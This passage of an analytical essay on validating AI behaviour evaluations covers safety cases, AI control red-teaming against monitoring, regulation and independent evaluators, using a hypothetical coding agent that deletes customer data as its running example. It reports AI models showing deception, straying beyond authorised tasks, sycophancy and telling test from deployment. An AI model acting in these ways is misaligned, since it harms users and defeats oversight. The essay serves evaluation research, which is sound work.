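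The two meanings of "structural validity" differ even more. If carefulness is a single trait, agents that ask before deleting a file should also tend to check for backups and read error messages. For a psychologist, a test whose results fit that pattern has structural validity. Zeigler's term concerns how an agent decides what to delete, and the test may reveal nothing about that. Agent D, which wipes any database whose name begins with "temp", might still ask before deleting, check for backups and read error messages when working on any other database.

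### Traits and conditions

Test theory is the better guide when the claim is about a trait. It includes checks that simulation theory lacks, such as discriminant validity, which requires a test to distinguish between qualities that ought to be distinct. An agent may delete nothing because it is careful, because it refuses every difficult task, or because it doesn't know the command. A company that wants to advertise its agent as careful has to show that its test can distinguish care from timidity and ignorance.

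Knowing a trait would also be more useful to the company than knowing a rate, because a careful agent should be careful in situations that no test has included. But this works only if AI models have such traits. Psychologists support claims about constructs with a nomological network, a map of how the constructs relate to one another and to observable things. Salaudeen and colleagues say that an explicit network of this kind is missing for AI. There is also some evidence against assuming that the traits are stable. In Gringras's experiment, whether GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6 looked less sycophantic depended on whether the questions came with lettered options. If both versions of the questions measured the same trait, the two models should at least have ranked in the same order on both.

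Simulation validity is best suited to claims about behaviour in stated conditions, such as "in projects like these, with these permissions, the agent deletes data in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks". Such a claim is less reassuring than a promise that the agent will be careful, but the company is more likely to be able to support it.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft. The writer of a safety case starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims that together would establish it, and attaches evidence to each. A reviewer can then see which evidence supports which claim and which assumptions connect them.

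The company's sentence is too absolute for this purpose, so suppose it claims instead that customers will hardly ever lose data permanently. Its safety case might rest on three smaller claims:

- The agent seldom tries to delete live data. The evidence is the 10,000 clean tasks, and the assumption is that the sandbox resembles customers' work.
- If the agent does try, a separate program blocks the command. The evidence is a set of tests on that program.
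- If a deletion gets through, the company can restore the data from a backup. The evidence is a series of practice restorations.

A safety case can limit the damage if the sandbox is a poor guide, because the sandbox's validity matters only to the claim about what the agent tries to do. Suppose the agent tries to delete live data in at most 3 in 10,000 tasks, the blocker misses 1 attempt in 100, and 1 restoration in 100 fails. If these failures are independent, customers permanently lose data in at most 3 in 100 million tasks. Even if the sandbox is worthless as evidence and the agent tries to delete live data in every task, the rate rises only to 1 in 10,000.

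The weak point of this arithmetic is its assumption that the claims are independent. At PocketOS, the agent wiped the backups along with the production database. If the coding agent can also reach its customers' backups, the third claim adds nothing when the company needs it, and the bound rises from 3 in 100 million to 3 in a million.

In *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (2025), Korbak, Clymer and colleagues outline a case of this kind for the claim that a hypothetical agent working inside an AI company won't smuggle out sensitive information. For evidence, a red team deliberately builds AI models to steal data, then tests them against the company's monitoring in an imitation of the real workplace. The argument depends on the red team having brought out the AI model's full ability to steal data, the monitoring working at least as well in deployment as in the test, and the developers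 extrapolating cautiously from the test to deployment.

The developers don't need to know whether the agent behaves the same way in tests as in deployment, because the red team has already made it behave as badly as it can. An agent that recognises the test therefore gains little by pretending to be good. The test setup doesn't have to match deployment either, as long as it is no easier for the controls. Zeigler's grades require agreement in both directions, but a safety case can often rely on a simulation that overstates the danger.

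The company could take the same approach: order its agent to destroy data and see what gets past the blocker. If the blocker lets through commands on any database called "temp", a determined red team may well find the gap without suspecting that Agent D has a rule about such names. But the claim about monitoring in deployment is still a validity claim. If a customer connects a tool that bypasses the blocker, the red team's results don't cover it.

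Anthropic's *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) makes a similar argument about a real AI model, Claude Opus 4, though not in the strict format of a safety case. It puts the risk that the model's own misaligned actions would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not completely negligible". The argument rests partly on evidence that Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals, and partly on evidence that it lacked the skill to carry out complex sabotage undetected. The evidence about goals depends on the model's behaviour in tests predicting its behaviour elsewhere. The evidence about skill depends on this much less, but it gets weaker as AI models become more capable.

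People can also write a safety case for a conclusion they have already reached. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Engineers had completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for some 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. An AI company could easily make the same mistake if its system had completed 10,000 tasks without a problem and the company had a launch date to meet.

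### Can anyone validate a model of an open system?

Some philosophers and scientists think nobody can establish the central claim in such arguments, that a simulation has been shown to represent reality. *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) made this case about simulations that governments were using to decide where to bury nuclear waste, such as simulations of groundwater.

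Their argument depends on the difference between closed and open systems. In a closed system, such as arithmetic, all the premises are stated, so a proof can establish that a claim is true. Groundwater is an open system because geologists measure the rock at a few places and infer the rest, and conditions outside the model can change. If a prediction fails, the theory may be wrong, the measurements may be wrong, or something outside the model may have interfered.

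A successful prediction isn't conclusive either. Oreskes and colleagues give the example of someone who says, "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home." Finding this person at home doesn't prove that it is raining. Similarly, a simulation may match the observations because it is right or because two of its errors cancel out, and several different models may match them equally well. Oreskes and colleagues conclude that observations can confirm a model to a greater or lesser degree but can never show that it is true. They object to the word "validated" partly because it suggests to the public that someone has shown the model to be true.

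A coding agent used by customers is a very open system, because its surroundings change whenever someone installs a new tool or gives a live database a misleading name. Moore's theorem leads to a similar conclusion about the agent itself, since no finite set of tests can rule out every other machine that would have given the same results.

Defenders of validation reply that engineers never claimed their models were true. *Testing Ecological Models* (Rykiel, 1996) defines validation as showing that a model is accurate enough for its intended use within the range of conditions where it applies. NASA's definition also refers to intended uses. For example, a map of the London Underground gets the distances wrong, but passengers can rely on it to see where to change trains.

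I think this reply works, but only for claims with stated limits. If a company claims a deletion rate for specified projects and permissions over the next three months, it is claiming fitness for a stated use and can gather evidence for that. The reply doesn't work for a claim that an agent "will not delete user data", because that claim states no limits. It is also harder to apply to a general-purpose product, whose intended use is whatever customers want to do with it.

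Oreskes and colleagues also advise using models to challenge existing beliefs instead of confirming them. For the company, that would mean putting fewer resources into another 10,000 ordinary tasks and more into tasks the agent seems most likely to fail.

### The European code

Regulators have mostly taken their vocabulary from test theory. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission released in July 2025, is the most detailed example. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable AI models, those that could pose what the Act calls systemic risks.

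Developers who sign the safety chapter commit to evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. They must test the model with tools and software that match those customers are expected to use, and minimise the risk that it deceives its testers. They must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is comparably safe to an existing one or they can't find a suitable evaluator after reasonable efforts (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

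Before release, the developer sends the EU's AI Office a report that resembles a safety case. It must justify the decision to accept the risks and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, which is similar to stating a domain of validation. The developer must update the report if, for example, new developments seriously undermine the external validity of its evaluations. It must normally update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months.

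The Code also requires monitoring after release, but it does not require developers to record a forecast and compare it with the outcome. They must estimate the probability and severity of harm, though a label such as "unlikely" is enough. The closest provision concerns the safety margin, the allowance developers must make for errors in their risk assessments. The Code gives the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as an example of what to take into account when setting this margin. A developer can hardly know that accuracy without having checked some earlier assessments against what happened, but the Code does not require such checks.

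The company's claim may fall outside these rules. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. An agent that accidentally wipes one customer's database doesn't obviously fall under any of them. If the agent seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, the developer would normally have to report it, but only after the damage had happened, within two days of learning of the AI model's involvement.

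### Voluntary guidance on testing

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary. The practices include making tests reflect real use, reporting the uncertainty in scores and not generalising beyond what a benchmark covers, according to Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026). These habits are sensible but far from universal. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

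According to Smith, the draft of AI 800-2 says that automated benchmarks work best on tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time, and less well when conditions change or a person takes part. This limits how well AI 800-2 fits the coding agent, because customers' projects often change and customers interrupt. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), a response from a small organisation, recommends treating behavioural safety as a separate area of evaluation.

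Government institutes from nine countries and the European Union have since agreed on guidance that builds on the NIST draft. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to state in advance what they are measuring, imitate real conditions of use as far as is practical, and check automatic graders against human judgement on a representative sample. But it does not cover tests of agents, tests of how likely an AI model is to behave in a certain way, or the interpretation of results, all of which the company's claim involves. This was the Network's first such guide, and it says it may cover these areas later. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members were still discussing the difficulties of evaluating agents.

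Two other NIST documents deal more directly with deployment. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (draft, August 2026) sets out a four-stage method for designing assessments of an AI system's real-world effects. AI 800-4 summarises current practices and difficulties in monitoring AI after release. An organisation could use both to design a check on its forecasts, but neither requires one.

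### Auditors and evaluators inside the companies

The White House finished a separate voluntary framework for testing advanced AI models in August 2026. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported at the time that the White House had not disclosed the document, the measures it would use or the starting date. So outsiders couldn't tell whether the framework included any way to check predictions.

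In September, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six of them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they have a common standard. The announced terms don't include comparing test results with later behaviour.

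Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further by letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), six staff of the nonprofit METR now have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announces agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a defined scope. These evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

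These arrangements could give outsiders access to both the test results and the deployment records, which they rarely have. An embedded evaluator who saw both could check a forecast without taking the developer's word for it. Neither company has announced this as part of the evaluators' job, and the scope that OpenAI agrees with each evaluator may or may not allow it.

### What OpenAI learned by not releasing a model

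Tests can now stop a release. OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. Test results now carry more weight than they did in April 2025, when OpenAI launched the sycophantic GPT-4o update even though some of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly off.

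The decision also means that nobody will find out whether those test results would have held in deployment. Suppose a developer tests ten AI models, releases the six that pass and shelves the other four. If one of the six misbehaves with customers, the developer learns that the tests wrongly cleared it. It doesn't learn how many of the four would have behaved well. Releasing only models that pass is sensible, but it gives the developer almost no evidence about how often its tests fail models that are safe to release. Over time, the developer could make its tests much too strict, or strict about the wrong things, without noticing. Having its own staff use the shelved models carefully could provide some of the missing evidence, although staff differ from customers.

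### Does anyone have to check a forecast?

None of the published rules and commitments described here requires a developer to record a forecast of an AI model's behaviour and check it after release.

| Rule or practice | Status | Closest it comes to checking a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, as a way to comply with the law | Monitoring after release, updated reports, and a safety margin that may reflect past accuracy |
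| NIST AI 800-2 | Voluntary draft | Tests that reflect real use, with stated uncertainty |
| International Network's guide | Voluntary | Tests that imitate real conditions where practical |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Outside auditors, with standards for internal controls to follow |
| Embedded evaluators | Agreements with each company | Independent reports, within an agreed scope |

OpenAI's published comparisons for GPT-5.4 show that a developer can do it, but OpenAI chose to make them and could stop.

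One reasonable objection to making such checks compulsory is that a developer penalised for wrong forecasts would have an incentive to predict the worst, or to be too vague to be proved wrong. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring numerical rates and scoring them with a rule like the one Williams and colleagues used, which penalises forecasts that are too high or too low. Another objection is that deployment records are private, so someone with access would have to do the comparison. Embedded evaluators are the obvious candidates.

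Rare failures are a more serious problem. Suppose the company forecasts that its agent will delete data in 1 in 10 million tasks, and customers run a million tasks in the first month. The chance of a month without deletions is about 90% if the forecast is right, and still about 74% if the true rate is three times as high. A month without deletions would therefore be only weak evidence for the forecast over the higher rate.

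Compulsory checks would work best for common misbehaviour, such as false claims about tools, because a few weeks of records would be enough to score a forecast. For the permanent loss of a customer's data, a regulator would learn more from checking the permissions, the blocker and the backups.
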